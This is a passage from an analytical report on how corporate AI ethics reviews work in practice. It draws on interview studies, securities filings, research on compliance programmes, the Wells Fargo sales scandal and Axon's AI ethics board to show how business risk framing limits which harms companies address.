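Ethics review justified as compliance and risk control leaves out harms that are legal, expensive to prevent and not in the news. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a fairness fix hurts the product and there is no near-term legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Three interviewees said that work on explaining AI decisions and giving users more control lost resources as their teams moved towards legal compliance. Small groups of users also lost out. An engineer wanted to promote local content to help people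 take part in civic life, but the team that owned the product objected that this "little sliver of content" would not affect its main targets.

Reducing a company's risk can create a new harm. A company may block or alter any output that mentions certain identities, which makes embarrassing answers less likely but also prevents the system from discussing those groups. Executives at one platform wanted to reduce all civic and political content, and staff had to point out that some of it was valuable to society.

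The study relies on what ethics staff remembered and chose to tell. Product managers might call some of the rejected requests impractical or poorly supported, and Ahlawat and colleagues had no company records to check against. Still, people at very different companies gave similar accounts of which arguments worked.

### An invented example

This invented example shows how a company can refuse a worthwhile repair without anyone making a mistake. An ethics team discovers that its company's budgeting app gives some users the wrong dates for their bills. If the company does nothing, users will lose $6 million in late fees. The repair costs $2 million. The defect has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, which would cost the company $5 million in fines, compensation and lost business.

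Company risk is therefore 10 per cent of $5 million, or $0.5 million. The repair costs $2 million, so the company refuses it, even though it would prevent $6 million of harm and leave the company and its users $4 million better off in total.

More generally, a company that considers only its own risk will make the repair when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of exposure, *L* is the company's loss if the defect is exposed, and *C* is the cost of the repair. The harm to users does not appear in this condition. With *L* at $5 million and *C* at $2 million, the decision changes once the chance of exposure passes 40 per cent.

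| Harm to users | Chance of exposure | Company's loss if exposed | Company risk | Decision on a $2 million repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 10% | $5 million | $0.5 million | Refuse |
| $6 million | 40% | $5 million | $2 million | No financial preference |
| $6 million | 50% | $5 million | $2.5 million | Repair |
| $6 million | 10% | $25 million | $2.5 million | Repair |

Journalists, outside researchers and whistleblowers raise the chance of exposure, while courts and regulators mainly raise the loss that follows it. The company's risk is the chance multiplied by the loss, so raising either has little effect when the other is close to zero. At a 10 per cent chance of exposure, the loss would have to exceed $20 million before the company made the repair, and reach $60 million before the company's risk equalled the harm to users. A law could also require the repair, or require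 the company to report the defect, which would make exposure nearly certain.

A higher chance of exposure also makes secrecy more valuable. Suppose the chance is 50 per cent, but the company could cut it to 10 per cent by restricting who sees the ethics team's findings. Its expected loss from exposure would then be $0.5 million, so secrecy would be cheaper than the repair if it cost less than $1.5 million. Stronger penalties for the original harm therefore work better alongside penalties for concealment and protection for whistleblowers.

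The ethics team can change the decision on its own if it finds a fix that costs less than $0.5 million, which helps explain why ethics staff strongly prefer easy fixes.

Real companies rarely know any of these numbers, and some executives would pay for the repair because they don't want to hurt their customers. The example shows only what a company has a financial incentive to do when company risk is the accepted reason for acting.

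### Which harms companies recognise now

Evidence from company disclosures fits the example quite well. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm with the risks the companies involved had described to the US securities regulator. Companies must tell the regulator about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so these filings indicate which harms a company regards as its own financial problem. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news and the concentration of power.

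In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the type of risk in the chatbot incident both before and after it happened, but never the type of harm the news outlets suffered.

The harm from fraud is plainly financial, yet the relevant risk never appeared in the filings for 42 per cent of incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation. In most of these incidents, someone misused a company's system, for example to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook. The victims lost the money, and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so *L* in the example is small however large the harm is.

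Companies write filings for investors, so the filings unsurprisingly leave out harms that cost investors nothing. They also don't show what an ethics team reviews. Allmendinger and colleagues also describe some companies that changed their products. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Both changes followed outside pressure, but a few examples can't show how often companies act without it.

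Companies can quickly come to recognise a wider range of harms. Before 2024 the filings did not cover 85 per cent of incidents in which discrimination or toxic content harmed groups of people or society, but that share has since fallen to 3 per cent. The change followed the release of ChatGPT and came at about the same time as new European rules, and the data can't separate these causes. Coverage of social system harms has hardly improved, with 96 per cent of those incidents missing from the filings since 2024.

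In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including annual reports and documents on AI governance, for any acknowledgement of 24 types of AI risk. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human intentions or values. Almost no company mentioned the concentration of power or the race to deploy AI at the expense of safety, two of the risks that a panel of 272 experts considered most severe.

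A person who suffers discrimination can often sue under existing law, but it is hard to see who could sue over an industry-wide race. This may explain part of the gap, though companies may also disagree with the experts. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the five risks companies acknowledged most, so they don't ignore every severe risk. The sample also leaves out several developers of the most capable systems because those companies were not publicly listed.

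### What has changed since the interviews

The most comprehensive check on the older interviews is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published up to August 2025. The review found real progress. Before about 2023, ethics work often depended on a few enthusiasts, and many developers had never tested a system for fairness. Later studies describe specialised jobs, established fairness tests, better documentation and committees that oversee the work. The improvised arrangements that Metcalf and colleagues found in 2019 therefore do not describe a large technology company today well.

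The priority companies give ethics work has changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, report that companies often put it behind other AI development. Staff still win support by pointing to present or future regulation. In the four surveys that asked practitioners to rank concerns, privacy consistently came first, which Deng and colleagues link to the strong influence of privacy law. Work on explaining AI decisions also gained support at some companies once customers asked for it. Most of the studies rely on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research.

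Compliance departments now play a large part in governing AI. In Ethisphere's *The Cobbler's Children* (2026), a survey of ethics and compliance leaders at 134 mostly very large organisations, 63 per cent reported a formal role in AI governance. Among the 117 who answered a question about safeguards, 85.5 per cent had a written policy on the use of AI, but only 31.6 per cent monitored or audited that use. The survey's sponsors sell services to compliance departments, and the figures are only a rough guide.

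A compliance approach can narrow the questions a company asks about AI. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) says the question is no longer "Should we use AI?" but how to use it responsibly, in line with regulation and in a way that will last. It does advise companies to check whether the EU AI Act prohibits a particular use. A company that follows this approach would therefore ask whether to build a product at all if the law might prohibit it, but might not ask the same about a harmful product that is legal.

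### OpenAI's change of vocabulary

The public language of AI companies has moved in a similar direction. Wilfley and colleagues' study of OpenAI's website found "ethics" and related words in only 16 of 424 articles, and 11 of those 16 contained such a word only once. The article with the most uses announced the appointment of a chief compliance officer, and the word appeared there as part of the officer's previous job title at Uber. OpenAI had labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used an ethics word in the text.

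"Risk" appeared 386 times in the articles from 2024. Safety language also became more procedural, with phrases such as "safety incident", "safety check" and "safety testing". Ethics words were more common in OpenAI's research publications, where they appeared in 31 of 180. Two of the three publications that used them most had co-authors from outside the company. OpenAI's choice of words seems to depend on the intended readers and the co-authors.

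Wilfley and colleagues interpret the pattern as ethics washing, but their evidence for the change in vocabulary is much stronger than their evidence for that charge. Safety is different from company risk, and a company that tests whether its model could help someone build a weapon is considering harm to other people, whatever it calls the work. Word counts can also mislead. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions.

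A more modest interpretation is that OpenAI prefers to write about problems a team can test for and manage. That would fit an attitude Metcalf and Moss found among technology companies, which Stanford HAI reports as "If we can't measure it, we can't fix it". Questions about who should benefit from a system, or whether anyone should build it, are much harder to measure.

### Is there another way to get anything done?

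Ethics staff can reasonably reply that they don't control the products and have to use arguments that the people in control will accept. If a company removes a dangerous feature because a lawyer is worried, its users are just as safe as if it had acted out of concern for them. *Minimum Viable Ethics* takes the term "soft resistance" from Richmond Wong's research on designers who try to change their companies from within. These designers may look timid to outside critics but radical to their colleagues. They use business language to introduce values that the company would otherwise ignore, and some of the changes become routine.

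However, a manager who supports fairness because it is profitable has a reason to withdraw that support once it no longer is. Deng and colleagues found several studies in which companies adopted ethical practices only when they suited the business, or used them mainly for public relations. Practitioners said that profit-based arguments were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. Researchers have found similar symbolic compliance in other fields. An ethics team that depends on company funding also has to keep proving its value to the people who could close it.

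Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff also narrowed their requests and projects in advance because they expected product teams to object, so a low rate of refusals by those teams proves little.

The reply is convincing as advice to an individual employee, but it is a poor defence of a company that will listen to no other kind of argument. In the invented example, an ethics worker who reports only the $0.5 million of company risk may get a hearing, but the executives never learn about the $6 million. The worker could report both figures. European sustainability rules already include a similar principle, "double materiality", under which a company reports its effects on other people as well as the risks to itself. None of the ten topics in those rules deals specifically with AI. Executives who saw both figures could still refuse to pay for the repair, but they would know what it would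 prevent.

Timing may matter as much as language. The practitioners in *Making the Right Thing* who rejected AI ideas on ethical grounds did so when dropping an idea still cost little, so the study gives little evidence of what they would do with a harmful product that was already making money.

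## What does the record of older corporate compliance programmes show?

Companies had ethics codes, hotlines and compliance officers decades before they had AI ethics boards, so researchers have had much longer to study what these older programmes achieve. Most of them deal with offences the law already defines, such as fraud, bribery and discrimination, whereas many of the harms an AI ethics body looks for are legal. If the older programmes often failed to stop clear lawbreaking, an AI ethics body in the same position has a harder task.

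### Why American companies have compliance programmes

In the mid-1980s a whistleblower at the US Department of Defense exposed fraud and kickbacks among its suppliers. Fifty-five suppliers agreed to adopt codes of conduct, train their staff and open hotlines, which largely fended off regulators, as the law professor Kimberly Krawiec recounts in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003).

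The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the rules federal judges use to set punishments, was soon deciding how to fine convicted companies. One early proposal would have set the fine at the harm done divided by the chance of detection. The budgeting app in the invented example, with $6 million of harm and a 10 per cent chance of exposure, would be fined $60 million. The Commission found the proposal unworkable because nobody could measure either quantity reliably. Its 1991 guidelines instead reward companies with compliance programmes, and some people in the industry called the guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991". Business groups had lobbied hard for the provision.

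An effective compliance programme can substantially reduce a company's fine for a crime. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2024), a judge starts with a base fine, which is often the company's gain from the crime or the loss it caused. The judge then multiplies it by a figure that depends on the company's culpability score. Every company starts with five points, which puts the multiplier between 1 and 2. An effective compliance programme removes three points, which lowers the multiplier to between 0.4 and 0.8. On a base fine of $10 million, the range falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

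To earn this credit, a company needs written standards, training, monitoring, a safe way for employees to report offences, and a senior person in charge. In 2004 the Commission tightened the criteria, partly in response to the law Congress passed after Enron, as it explained in *Effective Compliance and Ethics Programs in Chapter Eight*. Companies must now also promote an ethical culture. They generally lose the credit if senior managers took part in the crime or condoned it. A narrow exception, in place since 2010, requires among other things that the compliance chief reports directly to the board and that the programme caught the offence before any outsider did. American sentencing rules therefore already give very little weight to an ordinary compliance programme when the misconduct is of the kind that worries Bietti most.

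### Krawiec's objection

After a crime, a judge has to decide whether a company's compliance programme was a serious effort that failed or a façade. Codes, training records and hotlines look much the same in both cases. Krawiec argues that a company that profits from breaking the law can therefore copy the outward signs of a good programme and treat the cost as insurance. Honest companies also have to pay for procedures they may not need, in case an employee commits a crime.

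The budgeting app shows how much this could matter. Exposure would have cost that company $5 million, and the repair $2 million. If a cosmetic programme cut the loss by 60 per cent, to $2 million, the company would have no financial reason to make the repair even if exposure were certain. (Sentencing credit reduces only the fine, so the real effect would be smaller.)

Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the kind of programme the Commission recommends, and none showed that it deterred lawbreaking. One, by M. Cash Mathews, examined the actions that four federal regulators took against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980 and found little relationship between codes of conduct and violations. In another, Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers compared companies' programmes with their breaches of workplace safety law. The programmes made no difference to the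 total number of violations, and companies with more of the recommended features had a higher number of wilful and repeated violations, the type that managers are most likely to know about. The researchers suspected that some companies were using their programmes as cover. Companies with bad safety records may also have built up their programmes because they were in trouble.

Codes on their own seem to do even less. Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies. They could not give specific examples of the code changing what they did, and some had never looked at it.

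Krawiec objects that the legal system gives compliance programmes a great deal of credit on very little evidence. She doesn't conclude that the programmes are useless, and she thinks most managers sincerely want to obey the law.

Judges have rarely given convicted organisations credit for an effective compliance programme. Only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced between 1992 and 2021 received it, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022). The Commission also reports that 89.6 per cent had no programme at all, and suggests that this may have contributed to their prosecution. That is a weak argument for the programmes, because many convicted organisations are small firms, which rarely have one, and prosecutors may let a large company with a respectable programme settle without a conviction, which keeps it out of the figures.

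### The Justice Department's test

The more valuable reward therefore comes before sentencing, when prosecutors decide whether to charge a company and what settlement to accept. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* sets out how they should judge a programme. Its fifth version dates from September 2024 (Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues, 2024, *Key Insights from DOJ's September 2024 Update*). *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026) still treated that version as the standard in March 2026.

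Prosecutors have to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company gives it enough money and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. The 2024 version of the guidance puts more emphasis on whistleblowers, lessons from past misconduct and compliance officers' use of data, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Compliance Guidance* (2024). One question is whether the company gives compliance staff technology comparable to what it uses to make money. The guidance partly answers Krawiec's objection, since a company with only a code and a training video should fail. But prosecutors still judge the programme after the event, largely from records that the company supplies.

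The guidance now covers AI. Prosecutors should consider whether a company has assessed the risks of the technology it uses and taken steps to reduce them. Nicole Argentieri, who then headed the department's Criminal Division, gave the example of AI-generated "false approvals and documentation", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*. Prosecutors should also ask how the company checks that its AI is reliable and lawful, and what part human judgement plays in those checks. All of this concerns AI as a possible source of crime, so a company whose AI product harms outsiders without breaking the law could easily pass.

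### Programmes that employees believe in

Research on how employees see their company's programme has found better results. Treviño and colleagues (1999), in *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, surveyed employees at six large American companies. They distinguished a compliance approach, which relies on rules, monitoring and punishment, from a values approach, which tries to build a shared commitment to behaving well. The values approach worked best, and was associated with less unethical and illegal behaviour and a greater willingness among employees to give managers bad news or report violations. Its main elements included fair treatment of employees and rewards for ethical conduct.

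A culture of unquestioning obedience and self-interest did the most damage, along with employees' belief that the programme existed only to protect top management from blame. If staff come to share Bietti's view that an AI ethics body exists mainly to protect the company, they are likely to stop raising problems, and the body will then do a poor job of protecting even the company.

Rules still had some value. In *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs* (1999), Weaver and Treviño studied one large financial company and found that employees who thought its programme was about compliance reported better results on four measures, compared with seven for those who thought it was about values.

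These studies are the main evidence that ethics programmes can reduce misconduct, but they relied on the same employees to describe both the programme and the misconduct. People who like their employer will tend to rate the programme well and report less misconduct. The effect of a programme is also hard to separate from that of decent managers, who may reduce misconduct with or without one. Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs* concludes from several other surveys that programmes are "at least somewhat successful", but says the formal parts may give a company a false sense of its own virtue.

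Gary Weaver and colleagues also asked why some programmes affect daily work and others don't. In research that Krawiec cites, they found that outside pressure, such as the Sentencing Guidelines, tended to produce codes and other formal features that had little connection with the rest of the company, as Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict. Support from top managers mattered more.

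### Banks that appointed a chief risk officer

Around the turn of the century, regulators tried to limit the risks banks were taking, and many banks appointed a chief risk officer. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that these banks then greatly increased their holdings of new, complex derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset or event. They studied 157 of the largest American banks from 1995 to 2010, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked.

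Pernell and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that risk officers had their own professional aim, which was to get the highest return for a given amount of risk, and they came to regard a bank's safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money. Pernell said in an American Sociological Association statement that they saw derivatives as tools for bringing risk "up to the edge of allowable limits". The second is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel free to be less careful afterwards. Once a bank had an officer in charge of risk, its other managers may have become less cautious.

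A bank that was already planning to trade more derivatives would also have had good reason to hire a risk officer, so the appointment may not have caused the whole increase. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) found the opposite pattern in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They scored the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States on how strong and independent their risk management was. Those with high scores in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held fewer of the mortgage securities that later collapsed, traded fewer derivatives and had a smaller share of bad loans.

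The two findings are compatible if a risk officer's authority matters more than the title. But cautious banks may be the ones that give risk officers authority. A 2010 law made a more direct test possible. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* (2019) used these thresholds to compare banks that had to create the posts with banks that did not. It found that risk fell after the law, but not because of the new committees and officers. The result applies best to banks near the thresholds, which are much smaller than the banks at the centre of the crisis. Still, the study has the strongest design of the three, and it does not support the idea that making a company create an oversight post will reduce its risks.

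### How courts come to accept a company's procedures

Laws against discrimination at work are vague about what an employer must do to comply. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argues that employers have largely decided this themselves, in a process she calls legal endogeneity. Personnel managers and lawyers devise anti-harassment policies and complaint procedures, and other companies copy them. Before long, people in the field expect any law-abiding employer to have them. Company lawyers then present them in court as evidence of good conduct, and judges, who see the same procedures in case after case, begin to accept them as such.

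In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested this on 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated. In one case that Krawiec collected, a woman had complained informally about harassment to three managers at the supermarket chain Publix. The court held that the company could not be said to know about the harassment, because its policy named other channels for complaints. In another, an employer won with a policy, a complaint procedure the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session.

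Using the same set of opinions, Krieger, Best and Edelman found in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (2015) that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on their procedures without examining them. Some of those employers may have deserved to win anyway. A judge may mention the company's policy in passing when a claim is weak, and the regression can only partly control for the strength of each claim.

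*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applies Edelman's account to technology companies. Privacy laws are also vague about what compliance requires, and companies respond with privacy policies, impact assessments, audits and software that vendors sell as a route to compliance. Waldman writes that "mere symbols of compliance are standing in for real privacy protections", a line that Axios quoted in *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) before the paper was published. An engineer can complete an assessment form without changing what data the product collects. The comparison with AI ethics is close because SAP's AI reviews also begin with an impact assessment.

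*Privacy Law's False Promise* draws on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and vendors' executives, along with product demonstrations and trade webinars. This is good evidence of how companies build their procedures, but it can't show how much worse privacy would be without them. The privacy scholar who interviewed Waldman for TeachPrivacy accepts many of these criticisms but still thinks many privacy programmes are "generally a good thing".

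### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had almost everything the Sentencing Commission recommends. It had a code of ethics, ethics training, an anonymous hotline called EthicsLine, an ethics committee, auditors and a team of internal investigators. Yet for more than a decade, branch employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for, because they feared losing their jobs if they missed sales targets. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales misconduct between January 2011 and March 2016.

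The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from a law firm. The lawyers held 100 interviews and searched 35 million documents. They found that the ethics programme had detected the improper sales practices early and that several people in it had understood the cause.

| Date | What the bank's own staff found or advised | What happened next |
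|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Investigators reported that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating, and suggested cutting or dropping the goals | The task force's memo to senior managers left this out |
| 2012 | A project team advised the branch division to stop raising sales goals | The division added training and monitoring, and lowered its goals slightly for 2013 |
| July 2012 | The head of corporate security warned auditors and others of a "spike" in serious cases | The auditors did not follow it up |
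| April 2014 | The executives' risk committee learned that the division had lost about 1,000 employees to such cases in 2013 | The heads of risk and personnel objected; the division's head accused the latter of "bullying" |
| May 2015 | The directors' risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals | Managers told it about 230, far below the total |

The programme's investigators looked for individuals who broke the rules and were good at finding them. They seem to have worked without interference from the business. But the bank treated each case as the fault of one bad employee, and nobody with the power to change the sales goals had to explain why there were so many cases. The auditors took the dismissals as proof that the controls were working. They rated the detection of sales misconduct "Effective" in December 2013, the month the *Los Angeles Times* published an exposé, and rated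 the division's culture "Strong" in both 2013 and 2014.

The other weakness was the lack of independent authority over the branch division. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, supervised both its risk officer and its head of personnel. The bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could not give the division orders, only try to persuade it. After one of Tolstedt's regional leaders complained to Loughlin about unrealistic goals, Tolstedt told that leader to stop talking to Loughlin.

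Until well into 2015, the bank's managers also thought of customer harm only as fees and penalties, so they saw little harm in an unwanted account that cost the customer nothing. The legal department concentrated on likely fines, damages and compensation, which it expected to be modest. This is the same calculation as in the budgeting app example, and here it underestimated even the cost to the bank.

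Wells Fargo abolished its sales goals in September 2016, after the newspaper article, a lawsuit by the city of Los Angeles and action by federal regulators. Its own investigators had suggested doing so twelve years earlier. There is some evidence that smaller reforms had already helped. Allegations of misconduct fell after 2013, when the bank began to ease its goals and pay more attention to the problem. It had also paused some of its monitoring for a time, which would have hidden cases, but the share of new accounts into which customers put money improved too. That share had dropped from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, and by 2016 it was above 95 per cent.

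The directors had an interest in blaming managers, and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, called the investigation a failure. The directors' report dates the first clear warning to the board to 2014. But the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, notes in its *Wells Fargo Sales Practices Lessons Learned Review* that from 2005 the board regularly received reports in which sales violations were the largest category of hotline complaints and dismissals. The office is equally critical of its own examiners, who had the same reports from 2010 at the latest, and there is no record that they looked for the cause.

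### From bank branches to AI products

The Wells Fargo findings apply most easily to AI companies that review their products one at a time. An ethics team could approve a hundred chatbots, each with sensible conditions, and never ask whether the company's targets for how long people use them were causing the problems it kept correcting. The team would need the right to examine those targets, and the people who set them would need a reason to listen. The survey evidence about employees' trust should also apply, since an AI ethics team depends on engineers for information, just as a compliance officer depends on other employees.

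Other findings may make AI ethics look worse than it is. A bank's compliance programme has to influence many thousands of people in branches across the country. An AI company makes a few important decisions about each model, and a correction made before release reaches every user at once. A capable review team might therefore achieve more than a compliance hotline could.

On the other hand, failure is harder to prove in AI ethics. A customer can say whether they asked for a bank account, but a person whom an algorithm has ranked unfairly may never find out. Wells Fargo's investigators had a rule, so they could count violations of it. Ethics staff who have only a principle such as "fairness" may have nothing comparable to count.

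The research on banks and courts is harder to apply to AI ethics. Chief risk officers came from a profession that wanted to maximise returns, while many AI ethics workers come from research or policy and have different aims, though they face similar pressure to show that they help the business. None of these studies tested whether an ethics board makes engineers less careful, as moral licensing would predict, but an experiment inside a company could test this. The process Edelman describes took decades of discrimination cases to develop, and reviews of AI ethics have no such history in court. Judges could still ask for evidence that a review changed the product before giving a company credit for holding it.

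## Who decides what an ethics body reviews, and who can overrule it?

Wells Fargo let its investigators pursue employees who opened false accounts, but kept the sales goals that the investigators had suggested cutting. Managers at an AI company have the same kind of control over an ethics body. They can decide what it reviews, what to tell it and when, and what to do with its advice.

### Control before, during and after a review

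Managers set the ethics body's agenda by choosing which products it reviews and what question it should answer. The reviewers of the call-centre tool could ask how the company should build it, but other people had already decided to build it.

Managers also decide what to tell reviewers about a product and when. Reviewers who learn about it while it is only an idea can suggest a different product, but a week before the launch they can suggest little more than a warning label. After the review, managers decide whether to follow the advice.

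The effects multiply. Suppose a company is working on 100 products that would harm people, and managers send half of them to the ethics body. The reviewers get enough information, early enough, to find the problem in 60 per cent of those, or 30 products. Managers accept the advice half the time, so the company corrects 15 of the original 100. If it promised to follow all ethics advice, it would still correct only 30, and managers who disliked the promise could send fewer products for review. An outsider who knew only that the company accepts half of its ethics advice would greatly overestimate how many harmful products it corrects.

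### One product team at a time

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms. They also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. These events were public, so their account of work inside product teams comes from the interviews. They contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the most secretive companies may be the least represented in the study.

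Most interviewees found product teams friendly, but the interviewees usually had no authority to require changes and little support from executives. A former engineer who had worked on AI ethics said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when the team held up a launch. Ethics workers therefore had to win over each product team separately. One found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person was in the room for the results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. A third needed engineers' time and had to message them often enough to get answers without annoying them.

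Ethics workers spent more time with teams that cared, and sometimes gave up on teams that were indifferent or irritated. The teams that most needed a review could therefore be the ones that avoided it. A director at a large technology company told researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems "rarely surface" there, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

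The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a product can go unreviewed simply because nobody thinks to ask for a review.

Ali and colleagues identify three barriers to ethics work, the first of which is that companies prioritise launching products. Product managers control the time and money needed for a fairness test or a new dataset. Their teams often came to the ethics staff after training the model, so a serious objection meant a delay. Reviews went better when they began with the idea for the product, and one ethics worker thought early contact would remove most of the anger about late objections.

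Performance measures are another barrier. Companies judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics had no accepted equivalent. An intern at a company that depended on holding users' attention had to look for proof that leaving the system alone would lose the company more money than slowing the system down. The intern never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before. Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them.

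Frequent reorganisations are another barrier because they break up the personal relationships that ethics workers depend on. For example, one intern had three managers in three months.

Because the work depended on individuals, they bore the risk themselves. An ethics worker who asks for a delay may threaten colleagues' targets and promotions. One said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky, because the development process had no place for such an objection. Another had started his company's AI ethics work but left because he expected to discover a serious problem close to a launch and have to act as a whistleblower, with no protection. Interviewees said the pressure was often worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. The study shows that ethics workers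 feared for their careers, but it can't show how often companies punished them.

A small minority described a more formal process, in which every project began with a compulsory impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive projects. Most of this minority liked the process. Microsoft and SAP now describe similar procedures, which depend less on a product team's goodwill, although a member of that team still completes the assessment form.

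### Product managers don't think they decide either

Ethics workers tend to see the product manager as the decision-maker. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, a study first posted in 2025 and published in June 2026, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. About half of the survey respondents called themselves product managers, and the others included designers and marketing staff. All used generative AI at work, but not all were building it into a product.

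The interviewees generally saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards set by their superiors, rather than "gatekeepers" who decide what the company may release. In the survey, 77 per cent said it was unclear what responsible use of AI meant, and 37 per cent said they lacked incentives for it. Some interviewees, usually at larger companies, assumed another team had dealt with it. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". If ethics workers believe product managers decide, and product managers believe specialists or executives do, a harmful product can reach the public without anyone having judged it.

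About 80 per cent of respondents had taken at least one step towards responsible use. The most common step was considering data privacy (47 per cent), which a manager can do alone. Only 25 per cent had audited an AI tool, and 14 per cent had run adversarial tests, in which people try to make a system misbehave.

These more demanding steps depended heavily on the company. The odds of adversarial testing were 14.4 times as high among respondents whose company had a policy on generative AI, after allowing for company size and industry. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5 per cent of people without a policy ran such tests, odds 14.4 times as high would mean that about 43 per cent of people with one did, a share about nine times as large. Respondents who reported committed leaders had 1.9 to 4.4 times the odds of taking each step in the survey.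 Clear incentives had a statistically significant link with audits and tests, but not with considering privacy or documenting how a system works.

A company that already cares about safety may both write a policy and run the tests, so the survey can't show that the policy caused the testing. The answers are also self-reported, and a manager has an obvious reason to say that someone else makes the difficult decisions. Google funded the study, and a large Californian technology company circulated the interview invitation.

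The interviews in both studies are anonymous, so nobody can compare what an ethics worker advised with what the company then did. That comparison is possible for Axon, a police-equipment maker, because its ethics board published reports and most of the board's members resigned publicly.

### Axon and face recognition

Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons and is the main American supplier of police body cameras, set up its AI ethics board in 2018 with outside experts in computing, policing, privacy and civil liberties. The company chose the first members, who then suggested and approved others. The board's role was to advise on products, not to approve them, according to its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon promised to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns.

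Members of Axon's advisory board had to keep products confidential during development, and permanently if Axon never released them. Otherwise they could speak and publish freely. Employees could take ethical concerns to one of the outside members. Few internal ethics bodies have had this much freedom, so Axon's board is a fairly favourable test of what an advisory board can do.

Axon's presentations filled so much of the early meetings that members of its ethics board had little time for discussion. On one occasion, members learned about a product shortly before they had to discuss it. They saw no ill intent in this. Axon then began sending material in advance and timing meetings to fit product development, and as of June 2019 it had never refused the board's requests for information.

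That month the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The board wanted Axon to wait at least until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races and sexes. Members had not decided whether using it on body cameras could ever be right, and they said no community should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process. Axon agreed not to put face recognition on its cameras.

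The board did influence the decision, but Axon probably gave up little by making it at the time. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and camera batteries could not support continuous scanning through an officer's shift. According to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025), Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said that face matching raised "serious ethical concerns" and also mentioned technological limitations. The board was also not the only source of pressure. In April 2018, a coalition of civil rights groups had called real-time face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical.

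Axon also withdrew a new tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected. That may be better evidence of substance, because the tool already existed, but Axon has not said what it expected to earn from it.

### The Taser drone

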